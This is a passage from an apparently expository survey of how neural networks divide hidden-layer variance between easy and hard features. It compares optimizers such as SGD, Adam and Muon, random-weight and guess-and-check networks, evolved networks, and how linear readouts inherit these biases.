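A more promising explanation is that the network builds the parity out of units that already respond to the easy feature. Jarvis and colleagues found that ReLU networks tended to reuse units in this way when trained to report the properties of objects in three contexts. The networks behaved as if they contained one group of units active in every context and three more that were each active in two, although a separate group for each context would have been a natural solution. The shared groups produced some wrong outputs, which other groups had to cancel. The networks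 learned this solution because it lowered the loss fastest. A group that is active in several contexts receives gradient from all of them. The tendency to share units was stronger with more contexts and more hidden layers.

Reusing the easy feature can raise its variance even if the network is improving only on the parity. Suppose the easy bit replaces the noise bit in the earlier pair of units, which combined the parity with a noise bit. The easy bit cancels out of the units' sum, but it explains a third of their variance, as much as the parity does. If the network scales up these units' activations to make the parity output more reliable, the easy feature's variance grows by the same factor as the parity's.

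The unit-by-unit observations fit this account but don't prove it. The units that came to carry the most parity signal were those that had carried the most easy-feature signal early on. In the task of Jarvis and colleagues, the contexts shared objects and some of their properties, so sharing units was useful. The single bit and the parity are independent, so the benefit of sharing is less clear. A general growth in activity is also a possible explanation. In the transformers, a feature's variance often increased even before training on it began, probably because the model uses the same weights at every position.

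If the network reuses units, the feature it learns first would keep its early share and then grow further, because that feature already occupies the units that the network enlarges for the next one. In that case, the hard feature should also benefit when it comes first. The pretraining curves of Lampinen and colleagues offer some support, because the variance explained by the hard feature's input patterns showed a similar late rise. The parity's value did not benefit enough to catch up with the easy bit, perhaps because much of the amplified activity encoded the individual patterns rather than their parity.

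## What changes when the optimizer changes

If the gap between easy and hard features comes from the way gradient descent moves through weight space, an optimizer that moves differently should change that gap. Optimizers affect which features a network's answers depend on. It is much less clear whether they also affect how much of the variance in hidden activations each feature explains, because few studies have measured this.

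### How three optimizers turn a gradient into a step

The weights of a layer form a matrix W, and their gradient is a matrix G of the same shape. Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has the gradient

G = [2 1; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying G by the input pattern (1, 1) gives (3, 3), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). The factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of G, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions. Gradient descent subtracts ηG, so it changes the layer three times as much along the first pattern as along the second.

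Adam keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). Apart from small corrections, its step is

w(new) = w − η m/√v

Without memory of past gradients, m/√v would be the sign of the current gradient, and every weight would move by the same amount. All four entries of G are positive, so the step would be a matrix of ones. That matrix turns (1, 1) into (2, 2) and (1, −1) into (0, 0), so the weaker direction gets no update. If G had 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the same rule would update both directions equally. Whether Adam evens out the directions therefore depends on how they line up with individual weights.

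Muon works on the whole matrix. Any gradient can be written as G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values to 1:

W(new) = W − η UVᵀ

In the example, UVᵀ is the identity matrix, so both patterns get equal updates. In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ to save time, and computes it from a running average of the gradient. Theorists mostly study spectral gradient descent, a simpler version that has no running average and computes UVᵀ exactly. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that Muon has become one of the new default optimizers and that DeepSeek used it to train its language model DeepSeek-V4.

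### Equal speeds with the same final shares

Gradient descent from small weights learns the features of a linear network one after another, because each grows at a rate set by its own signal. Dragutinović and colleagues show that spectral gradient descent learns them all at once, and they credit the result to Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*. Consider again a feature that enters a linear network's hidden layer through a weight a and leaves it through a weight b, both close to zero at first. With very small steps, the two weights follow

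a = b = min(t, √(c/v))

where t is time, c is the covariance of input and target, and v is now the variance of the input. The weights of every feature grow at the same constant speed until that feature fits.

In the two-bit copying task, c/v is 1 for both bits, so under spectral gradient descent the network finishes learning them at the same time. Their hidden variances grow as 0.25t² and 0.09t², so the common bit's share is 74% and the other's is 26% throughout training. Under gradient flow, the network learned the common bit sooner, and that bit's share rose to 99% before returning to the same final share of 74%.

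The two methods agree here only because the initial weights are tiny. Gradient flow conserves a² − b², whereas the spectral method conserves a − b because both weights grow at the same speed. If a starts at 1 and b at 0, and the network has to reach ab = 1, then a² ends at about 1.6 under gradient flow and 2.6 under the spectral method, which makes the feature's hidden variance about 60% larger under the spectral method. Random initial weights should not consistently favour the same feature, so this would mainly add variation between runs.

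Training steps are also finite in practice, and a spectral step stays the same size even when the remaining error is small. Dragutinović and colleagues found that after a network had essentially learned a feature, the feature's strength kept oscillating around its target. Spectral steps can also amplify small amounts of noise along directions that no longer matter for the task.

### A digit and a pixel

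To see whether this theory carries over to nonlinear networks, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to pictures of handwritten digits. Its position depended on the digit, so the shape and the pixel each predicted the label. They trained a small convolutional network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Muon. They then tested it on pictures without the added pixel and on pictures where the pixel was in the position for a different digit.

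The SGD network relied on the shape alone for much longer than the Muon network did. When shape and pixel disagreed, the SGD network ended up following the shape more often, and this preference was stable over a run of 100 passes through the data. The Muon network ended up following the pixel more often.

The label is a linear function of the pixel's position, so the pixel is the easy feature in the perceptron sense. Networks trained with SGD still relied more on the digit's shape. Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by signal strength, since a faint pixel is a weaker signal than a whole digit. SGD had done better than Muon on pictures without the pixel, but it did worse when they made the pixel brighter in training. A preference for strong signals can therefore look like a preference for simple features or the opposite, depending on the data.

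A linear decoder on the last hidden layer recovered both features perfectly throughout training, with either optimizer. The networks therefore differed in how much each feature influenced the answers. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute this difference to feature strengths, but they inferred the strengths from the answers, assuming that two well-learned features with strengths s₁ and s₂ influence the answers in the proportions s₁/(s₁ + s₂) and s₂/(s₁ + s₂). Each feature's share of hidden variance, on pictures where shape and pixel vary independently, would have been a more direct measure.

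### Shared and separate routes

In the routing task, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4 and its own encoder, and each destination had its own decoder. All signals passed through one shared layer with a 64 × 64 weight matrix. The network had to turn each number into a fixed output vector, the same for every source and destination. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairings. The network could learn one shared representation of the four numbers, which would also work for the other 35 pairings, or memorize the 14 pairings separately.

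Both SGD and spectral gradient descent fitted the training data perfectly. With SGD, the shared layer had a rank of about 4, the number of dimensions the task needs, and the network gave the right outputs for unseen pairings. With spectral gradient descent, the effective rank was much higher, and the network failed on the unseen pairings.

Dragutinović and colleagues attribute the difference to how many pairings use each route through the shared layer. Under gradient descent, a route used by more pairings grows faster because it receives gradient from all of them, so the shared solution outgrows the separate ones. Spectral gradient descent removes this advantage by setting all the singular values of the update to 1.

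This is clear evidence that the optimizer can change a hidden layer even when the training error is zero. But the two networks computed different functions on the unseen pairings, so their hidden layers are not two representations of the same computation. The rank of the weights also doesn't show how much activity each of the four numbers accounts for.

A similar experiment with a small transformer gave a less robust result. The model learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of various sizes. It generalized to a step size missing from the training data when trained with SGD, but not with Adam, AdamW (Adam with a different form of weight decay) or Muon. SGD's advantage disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues added layer normalization or the usual perceptron layers, or switched from squared error to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification.

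### Richer features with Adam

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found that Adam makes networks rely less on simple features than gradient descent does. They analyze a network with one hidden layer of rectified units, trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. One class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary between them is bent. They prove that gradient descent turns all the units towards the coordinate that separates the classes best, which gives a straight boundary. The memoryless version of Adam also uses the second coordinate and gives a bent boundary. The proofs assume fixed output weights and a simplified linear loss, but experiments with an ordinary classification loss gave similar boundaries.

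Other tests used images in which an easy feature competed with a hard one. In one, zeros had a red patch in the corner, while ones and twos had a green patch. When the colours were swapped at test time, a network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the pictures correctly, compared with 86% for one trained with Adam. The SGD network agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of the test pictures, while the Adam network agreed with it on 84%.

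Another dataset placed a handwritten zero or one above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues measured accuracies of 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam on the worst of the four combinations of digit and vehicle. When they retrained only the last layer on balanced data, accuracy rose to 71.0% and 84.7%. The SGD network's hidden layer therefore already contained much of the information about the vehicle, although the network's answers hardly depended on it.

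The test closest to the perceptron experiment used 50 input bits. The label was a complicated function of eight bits, and a single other bit had a correlation of 0.9 with it. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues again retrained the last layer, this time to report each feature separately, and measured how well its output correlated with the feature:

| Optimizer | Correlation with the eight-bit feature | Correlation with the single bit |
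|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Adam | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Adam reversed the order of the two features in the hidden layer. But the result concerns what a decoder can recover, and the networks had not learned both features equally well, so it doesn't measure representational bias.

Adam also doesn't always do better than SGD when features compete. In the digit-and-pixel experiment, it could do worse than SGD on images without the pixel, for the same reason as Muon.

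### Rare classes with Muon

The theory of equal speeds applies most directly to class frequency, because a rare class is a weaker direction in the data. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier with clusters of equal spread, the spectral method has a lower loss than gradient descent on the rarest class early in training, if that class is rare enough. The gap grows at least in proportion to time until the spectral method has fitted that class, and eventually disappears because both methods reach the same solution.

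Their experiments with image classifiers fit this. When some classes had 20 times as many training pictures as others, Muon and two simpler optimizers reached similar accuracy on the common classes, but Muon did better on the rare ones, especially early in training. Small language models trained on children's stories learned both rare and frequent words faster with Muon than with SGD or Adam.

However, Adam eventually nearly matched Muon on the pictures of digits and vehicles, and it did better on a dataset of sentence pairs. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) summarizes other work in which Muon learned rare classes better than Adam, matched it on frequent ones, and produced more even singular values.

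These results show that rare classes benefit, but not that they get a larger share of the hidden activity. In the two-bit network, the rare bit did not get a larger share.

### Shares under different optimizers

Lampinen and colleagues measured the shares in perceptrons with a separate output for each feature. Without dropout, the gap between the easy and the hard feature was large and similar with every optimizer they tried, including SGD, AdaGrad and Adam. AdaGrad, like Adam, adapts the step size for each weight, but it adds up all past squared gradients, whereas Adam averages recent ones. They also found varied biases in transformers trained with AdamW and image networks trained with Adam, so uneven shares are not limited to plain gradient descent.

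Dropout made the optimizers' results differ. With SGD and AdaGrad, the gap favored the easy feature at every dropout rate at which the networks learned, though it was smallest at moderate rates. With Adam and most of the other optimizers, the gap disappeared or reversed at moderate or high rates, but only at convergence.

A small calculation suggests why dropout might help the hard feature. Suppose two units have activations 3e + h and 3e − h, where e = ±1 is the easy feature and h = ±1 is the hard one. The output for h is half the difference between the units, and the output for e is a sixth of their sum. Now let dropout turn off each unit half the time and double its activation otherwise. This adds noise with a variance of 5 to the output for h, but only 0.56 to the output for e. Recovering the weak feature h requires large output weights, which also amplify the noise from the strong feature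 e. If h were three times as strong, with its output weights reduced to match, both variances would be 1.

Dropout therefore favors more even shares, at least in this example. It changes the training objective, so a reversal under dropout need not reflect an implicit bias of Adam. The optimizers may differ mainly in how far they move toward even shares late in training. That would fit the timing of the reversal and the smaller gap under SGD at moderate rates. It would not explain why the hard feature overtakes the easy one instead of just catching up.

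In transformers trained on the letter task with dropout, the feature biases stayed fairly consistent, even at convergence with over 99% accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the biases are less likely to reverse in larger models trained on more complex tasks.

### Hidden activity under Muon

No study up to late 2026 appears to have measured how much hidden variance individual features explain in networks trained with Muon. The closest is Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained an image transformer and the small language model GPT-2 with different optimizers, then measured how evenly the hidden activity was spread over its directions. Their effective rank is the entropy measure that gave 1.8 and 1.1 for the two-bit codes. These are averages over 12 layers:

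| Model | Optimizer | Effective rank | Held by the ten strongest directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformer | Adam | 1.86 | 96.4% |
| Image transformer | SGD | 3.39 | 92.0% |
| Image transformer | Muon | 6.88 | 89.0% |
| GPT-2 | Adam | 11.12 | 86.3% |
| GPT-2 | Muon | 16.00 | 82.7% |

Muon spread hidden activity most evenly on average, although SGD had a higher effective rank in some middle layers of the image transformer. Adam's activity was the most concentrated in that model, so "richer features" in the network's answers don't necessarily mean more evenly spread hidden activity.

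These figures do not show which features occupy the extra directions. They could encode hard features, or several of them could encode the same easy feature, like the two directions that followed the single bit in the perceptron. R² subtracts the average activity, but Ruan and colleagues don't mention doing so. Part of the strongest direction may therefore be a constant that all inputs share.

They also analyse a linear classifier in which each class has one component shared with similar classes, such as "dog", and one of its own, such as "beagle". At the same training loss, Muon leaves less imbalance between the two components than gradient descent or memoryless Adam. This is close to a comparison of shares, but the model has no hidden layer, so the representation in the proof is the set of output scores.

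The studies therefore measured quite different things:

| Study | Optimizers | What the features had to predict | What was measured inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | SGD, AdaGrad, Adam and others | A separate output each | Shares of hidden variance |
| Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues | SGD, Adam | One label | Decoding after retraining the last layer |
| Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues | SGD, Adam, Muon and others | One label | Decoding after retraining the last layer |
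| Dragutinović and colleagues, digit and pixel | SGD, Adam, Muon | One label | Decoding from the last hidden layer |
| Dragutinović and colleagues, routing | SGD, spectral gradient descent | One output vector per number | Rank of the shared layer |
| Ruan and colleagues | SGD, Adam, Muon | Image classes or the next token | Effective rank and decoding margins |

### One label or separate outputs

The difference in tasks may explain why the optimizer matters so much in some studies and so little in the perceptrons without dropout. When two features predict one label, the network can fit the training data with whichever it learns first, which leaves little gradient for learning the other. An optimizer that changes how fast the network learns each feature relative to the other can therefore change which one it relies on. When each feature has its own output, learning the single bit doesn't reduce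 the error on the parity. The network has to learn both, so a change in their relative learning speeds may affect only the path training takes, as in the two-bit network.

This account fits most of the results but is incomplete. In the routing task, no features compete for a label, yet the optimizers ended in different hidden layers. The training data there did not determine the function on the untrained pairings, whereas the perceptrons computed both features correctly on new inputs. The account also has not been tested directly, because none of these studies trained the same features both ways while varying the optimizer.

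Lampinen and colleagues' results for Adam may not carry over to Muon, which evens out the singular values of each weight update. Because training order had some lasting effect in the perceptrons, an optimizer that evened out how fast the two features are learned might narrow the gap slightly. But a network would not necessarily learn the parity much sooner with Muon. In the earlier calculation for a single unit, the parity's initial gradient was weaker than that of chance patterns in the training sample, and Muon would amplify those patterns too. The parity also has no linear direction in the inputs, whereas a rare feature corresponds to a weak direction in the data that Muon can strengthen.

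Muon could also affect the shares by discouraging the reuse of units, much as spectral gradient descent removed the advantage of shared routes in the routing task. If the easy feature rises late in the perceptrons because they build the parity from units that already carry that feature, Muon might weaken the rise even if the perceptrons learned the parity just as late.

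## What the architecture contributes without gradient descent

Every optimizer compared so far follows a gradient, so those comparisons cannot show what biases a network would have without gradient-based training. Networks with random weights can reveal those biases. There is plenty of evidence about which functions these networks compute, but much less about how strongly their hidden layers represent each feature.

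### From random weights to functions

A single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each −1 or +1, outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weight with the larger absolute value determines the sign, so the unit outputs x₁ or −x₁ if that weight is w₁, and x₂ or −x₂ if it is w₂. When both weights come from the same symmetric distribution, each of these four functions has a probability of one quarter. The other 12 functions of two bits, including XOR, never occur.

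A larger network can compute far more functions, but their probabilities are still very unequal. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 rectified units and one binary output. Seven bits form 128 patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The function at rank r had a probability close to

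P(r) = 1 / (128 r ln 2)

The most common function accounts for about 1% of random draws of the weights. If all functions were equally likely, its probability would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although this extrapolates far beyond what can be observed in ten billion draws. Every common function was simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten its list of 128 outputs. The choice of weight distribution made little difference.

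*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) connects this preference to the size of the weights. The analysis uses a simplified, discrete network that corresponds exactly to logical formulas in which ORs join terms made of ANDs. Random weights are exponentially more likely to produce functions with short formulas, and the length of a function's shortest formula corresponds to the smallest weight norm that can produce it. A function that outputs a single input bit needs one term, while the parity of four bits needs eight terms with four inputs each, one for every pattern with an odd number of ones.

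In this model, the property that makes a parity unlikely in a random draw also makes it require larger weights. A common cause of the two biases would have to be something like this, because weight size can affect both hidden activity and the choice of function. But the direction of the effect on hidden activity is uncertain. In the earlier minimum-norm calculation with one hidden layer, the feature that required larger weights received more activity.

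### Changing the preference for simple functions

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether random networks' preference for simple functions explains why trained networks generalize. They weakened the preference in ten-layer tanh networks by using larger random weights, which make complex functions more likely. They then trained networks with stronger and weaker preferences on 64 of the 128 seven-bit patterns and tested them on the other 64. The networks with a weaker preference made many more errors on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones.

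The preference for simple functions has to be strong to offset the number of complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. With ordinary weights, the probability of each function falls at about the same rate, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With the largest weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times likelier than average, but complex functions dominated because there were so many more of them.

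Bayes' rule gives the distribution that remains after one discards every network that fails to fit the training data S:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

Guess and check draws random weights until the network fits the training data. It returns each fitting function f with probability P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f and P(S) is the total probability of all fitting functions. Mingard and colleagues found that an approximation to this distribution predicted the main trends in the functions that SGD reached.

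One weakness of the experiment is that the random weights were also SGD's starting point, so making them larger changes how training proceeds as well as which functions are likely. The successful prediction supports the architectural explanation because it uses no information about training, but the starting point's effect on training could still account for part of the difference.

The preference for simple functions also depends on the network's components. *Neural Redshift* reports that networks of rectified linear units with random weights computed almost exclusively simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh or sine units, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Shortcut connections and layer normalization pushed networks towards simple functions, while width had no effect. An architecture that gives all frequencies equal weight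 produced functions that looked like noise, and it was practically useless even though it could be trained.

These differences carried over to trained networks. In one experiment, images showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour, and the digit and the colour each predicted the target. Multiplying every unit's input by a constant changed which one the networks relied on. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, a small constant favoured the colour, and a medium one made the digit easier to learn. Another task used modular sums, which resemble parities, and had three versions. Perceptrons with rectified units could fit all three but generalized only on the simplest. Some networks with other activation functions generalized on all three when the constant was well chosen.

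A network's simplicity bias can therefore change a great deal while the training method stays the same. *Neural Redshift* also describes an attempt to start gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones. Training did not end in a complex solution, so the starting function did not determine how complex the solution was. But all these results concern outputs, and they don't show how a network divides its hidden activity when it has to output both the colour and the digit.

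### Guess and check against SGD

If most networks that fit the training data generalize well, picking one of them at random should work about as well as training one with gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues argued in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) that this is roughly what happens. They trained networks with several gradient-free methods, including guess and check. With very few training examples, where these methods are practical, they found test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They concluded that good generalization does not depend strongly on the optimizer.

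Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and attributed the near-tie to how the SGD networks were initialized. Using LeNet, a small image network, and 16 MNIST images of handwritten zeros and sevens, they collected 2,000 networks per method that classified all 16 images correctly. When every initial weight was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialization that scales the weights to each layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%.

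The large weights had made SGD stop too soon. They produce large outputs, so once the network classifies the training pictures correctly, the loss and its gradient are already tiny. Guess and check avoids this problem because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number doesn't change the classes these networks predict. Its accuracy stayed about the same with every initialization. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training data, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case.

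Random networks that fit the training data made nearly five times as many errors as networks trained with SGD, which rules out the claim that SGD adds almost nothing, at least on this task. But the architecture also contributes a lot. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50%. The random networks' error rate is 33 percentage points lower than that, compared with 46 for a well-trained network. However, zeros and sevens are an easy pair to tell apart.

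Neither side can repeat the comparison at a realistic scale. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that the odds of randomly drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model, are one in a number with 360 million zeros. They think the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, in which training samples directly from the Bayesian distribution, is probably false for real networks. A weaker version seems reasonable to them. In this version, volume determines how likely training is to end in one low-loss region instead of another, while the optimizer affects where in the region it stops.

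### Width and depth in random networks

Peleg and Hein varied the size of their networks to further separate the influence of the architecture from that of SGD. Making the networks wider improved SGD's accuracy but hardly affected the accuracy of guess and check. The probability that a random network fitted the training data also stayed about the same. They therefore credited the benefit of width to SGD, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks.

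Adding layers lowered the accuracy of guess and check, while SGD's accuracy fell or stayed level. Peleg and Hein attributed this to the architecture. They found similar patterns in perceptrons and small residual networks, and on both digits and colour photographs. They could test only two-way classification with at most a few dozen examples, so they did not conclude that depth is harmful in general.

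Peleg and Hein's explanation for the effect of depth is less secure. Deeper random networks fitted the training data less often, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that these networks compute more complex functions. But random networks can also be biased towards giving every input the same answer, and a network that does so can't fit a training set with two classes. Deeper networks could therefore fit less often because their functions are too simple.

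Alexander and colleagues prove results that point the other way on both counts. They show that guess and check generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases in matrix factorization, where a model fills in the missing entries of a table by multiplying matrices of weights. To their knowledge, the width result is the first proof that guess and check can be inferior to gradient descent.

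A table with two rows and two columns shows why width can hurt. With a single hidden unit, the entry in row i and column j is a product aᵢbⱼ. Three known entries then determine the fourth:

Z₂₂ = Z₁₂ Z₂₁ / Z₁₁

If the true table has this form, every random model that fits the three known entries also gets the fourth right. With very many hidden units, each entry is a sum of many independent random products, and the four entries become practically independent, so knowing three gives no information about the fourth. Gradient descent from small initial weights can still find a simple table, because it strengthens a few directions first.

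Depth helps for a related reason. As you multiply more random matrices together, the largest singular value of the product grows relative to the others, so the table comes close to the form aᵢbⱼ even when the layers are wide. This is useful if the true table has a similar structure.

The theorem and the image experiments are consistent because depth changes which functions random weights tend to produce, and whether this helps depends on the target. Depth's effect on hidden activity therefore has to be measured directly rather than inferred from its effect on generalization.

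### Hidden activity before training

The untrained perceptron gives the most direct evidence about representations. Its penultimate layer represents the parity's 16 input patterns most strongly, then the easy bit, then the parity itself.

A calculation for a single, very wide layer reproduces this ranking. Suppose 32 bits of ±1 feed rectified units with random, normally distributed weights and no added constants. For two inputs, let ρ be the fraction of bits on which they agree minus the fraction on which they differ. The average product of a unit's activity for the two inputs is then proportional to

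κ(ρ) = 1/π + ρ/2 + ρ²/(2π) + ρ⁴/(24π) + …

The first term comes from the units' average activity, which R² ignores. The ρ term comes from single bits, and products of four bits first appear in the ρ⁴ term. Each input bit explains about 2.3% of the variance, while a four-bit parity explains about 0.00005%. Random units respond to all their inputs, and very little of that response tracks any one product of four bits.

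Most of the runs by Lampinen and colleagues put four copies of the easy bit in the input, which raises its share to about 9%. The 16 patterns explain about 9.5%, almost entirely because they contain the separate values of the four bits. Their large share in an untrained network therefore has almost nothing to do with their parity.

An untrained layer therefore already favours the easy feature. But training still has to increase that feature's share several times over and create nearly all of the parity's share. The architecture's initial bias could affect the outcome only through its effect on training.

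The idea that SGD behaves like random sampling is least reliable when networks learn new features. Mingard's thesis reports that stochastic optimizers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down in this case. Peleg and Hein similarly object that the earlier work behind this result relies on an approximation that needs infinite width. In the perceptrons, the hidden activity changes a great deal as the network learns the parity, so an account that works well only when hidden layers hardly change can't be expected to predict their final shares.

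### Random networks that copy two bits

We can still work out what guess and check would do to hidden shares in a very small case, the two-bit copying task with one hidden unit per bit. Each unit has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b. Guess and check draws all four weights from a standard normal distribution and keeps only the draws in which ab is very close to 1 for both bits.

The probability of a pair of weights is proportional to

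exp(−(a² + b²)/2)

Pairs of similar size, near a = b = 1, are therefore more likely than lopsided ones such as a = 10 and b = 1/10. Neither bit tends to get larger incoming weights, but the common bit varies more in the input, so it usually varies more in the hidden layer too. It has the larger share of the hidden-layer variation in about 80% of the draws that fit. Halving the standard deviation of the weights raises this to about 94%.

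A gap between common and rare features can thus appear without gradient descent. It comes from the data combined with a weight distribution that makes small weights more likely. This makes it harder to infer from such a gap how a network was trained.

No similar calculation is available for the easy and the hard feature. It would have to cover all the ways a deep network can compute a parity and how much of the weight space each takes up. Small weights are more likely in each draw, but there may be far more solutions with larger weights. Guess and check might therefore produce quite different shares for the two features than the minimum weight-norm solution does.

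### Depth and width in trained perceptrons

In trained perceptrons, depth increases the gap between the easy and the hard feature, while width makes little difference. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth in their work to the architecture. The larger gap in deeper perceptrons may have the same source, in which case it would also be architectural.

The parallel is only suggestive. Peleg and Hein could separate architecture from SGD because they compared trained networks with random ones that fitted the same data. Lampinen and colleagues varied depth only in trained networks, so their result combines the effects of both. The measurements also differ, since a network can generalize better or worse without any change in how it divides its hidden activity. The parallel also fails for width, which clearly improved SGD's accuracy on images but hardly changed how the perceptrons divided their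 hidden activity.

In the calculation for four stacked, very wide random layers, an input bit's share falls from 2.3% in the first layer to about 1.4% in the fourth, because more of the activity follows combinations of bits. Extra depth therefore slightly weakens the easy feature's lead before training, so something about training deep networks must turn this into a larger gap.

The architecture could matter through its depth in at least two ways, but both require a training process. In a deeper network, a preference for small weights can give a weaker signal to a feature that needs larger weights, and small initial weights delay the learning of later features for longer.

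### Colour, shape and shortcut connections

The image networks seem to be stronger evidence for an architectural effect. Convolutional and residual networks both learned colour first from the same pictures, but only the residual networks ended up favouring shape. In their pooling layer, colour dominated briefly before shape overtook it.

It isn't clear which part of the architecture causes the reversal. The convolutional network had five convolutional layers, the residual network was a standard 18-layer version, and the two pooled information over the image differently. When Lampinen and colleagues added shortcut connections to perceptrons, the easy feature kept its usual lead. This fits their suggestion that shortcuts favour features spread over a large area, because the perceptrons' input was a list of bits, which has no spatial extent. It would also fit if shortcuts had little to do with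 the reversal.

According to *Neural Redshift*, shortcut connections push random networks towards simpler functions. Residual networks, which have these connections, favoured shape over colour in their hidden activity. If the preference for simpler functions carried over directly, one would expect them to favour colour even more than convolutional networks do. The comparison is loose because the measures of simplicity in *Neural Redshift* were not designed to rank colour against shape. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about using the functions an architecture makes likely to predict how much of its hidden activity reflects each feature.

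The data can also reverse the architecture's effect, as happened when the pictures contained extra objects and each property had only two possible answers. Limiting the answers to two without adding objects only weakened the preference for shape, so the extra objects probably contributed more to the reversal. These results show at most that architecture and data together determine which feature dominates.

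### Evolved networks

Another way to avoid gradient descent is to evolve networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, with networks trained by SGD to draw the same pictures. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so each network draws one picture.

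Although the outputs were nearly identical, the hidden activity was very different. In the evolved network that drew a skull, individual units followed recognizable parts and symmetries, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the SGD networks, the units showed irregular patterns, and changing a weight usually distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD networks' representations fractured and entangled. They suspect such representations may also occur in large models and harm their ability to generalize and keep learning.

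The comparison shows that networks can produce the same output with different internal representations, but it does not isolate the effect of gradient descent. The evolved networks started small and grew over many generations, while people selected intermediate pictures unrelated to the final one. The SGD networks had the final picture as their target from the start. The difference in representations could therefore come from gradual growth, human selection or changing goals. Training with SGD on a similar series of pictures might also produce more orderly representations.

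The findings also call for caution because the study covers only a few pictures, which people had already singled out as interesting, and relies largely on visual judgments of the hidden patterns. In addition, a network that draws one picture has no separate outputs for an easy and a hard feature. Even in a perfectly orderly code, the easy feature could account for most of the variance.

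## How uneven representations affect later learning

In the explanations so far, uneven representation is an effect of coding, training or architecture. One interpretation is that it also helps cause simplicity bias, because later layers may learn to use a strongly represented feature before a weakly represented one.

### A readout with two features

Take the earlier layer of two units, whose activities are 3e and h, where e = ±1 is the easy feature and h = ±1 the hard one. Keep the layer fixed, and train a linear readout with weights w₁ and w₂ to predict a label y = ±1. Its output is

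ŷ = 3w₁e + w₂h = αe + βh

where α and β are the two features' contributions. If gradient flow minimizes ½E(y − ŷ)², the contributions change at the rates

dα/dt = 9 E[e(y − ŷ)]  and  dβ/dt = E[h(y − ŷ)]

The factors 9 and 1 are the variances of the two units. The size of the activity is squared because it multiplies both the gradient on the weight and the weight's effect on the output. If both features predict the label equally well and the weights start at zero, the easy feature's contribution at first grows nine times as fast as the other's.

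If both features always match the label, training stops when their weights, α for the easy feature and β for the hard one, sum to 1, with α at 0.9 and β at 0.1. When the features later disagree, the model's output follows the easy feature.

Now suppose that each feature matches the label with probability p, and that their errors are independent. The best readout then uses both equally, whatever their variances, and gradient flow eventually finds it. But the final adjustment is slow when p is high, because the features rarely disagree and few examples show that the readout relies too much on one of them. After three units of time, the contributions are as follows:

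| Probability of matching the label | Easy feature's part of the output, α/(α + β) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 83% |
| 1 | 90% |

Replacing the weaker unit with nine copies of itself, as in the earlier objection to measuring variance, would make the two contributions grow equally fast. The copies don't change the output of the finished network, but they affect what a new readout learns from that network.

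### New classifiers on a trained network

Lampinen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on perceptrons that had already learned both features. They trained new linear and nonlinear classifiers on the perceptrons' activity. The new label depended on both features with equal probability, and they varied that probability between datasets. They then tested the classifiers on data in which only one feature still predicted the label.

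When the features were poor predictors, the classifiers relied on both about equally. As the features became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy feature. Linear and nonlinear classifiers gave similar results.

The readout calculation gives the same pattern. It also implies that the preference should fade with longer training, unless the features predict the label perfectly.

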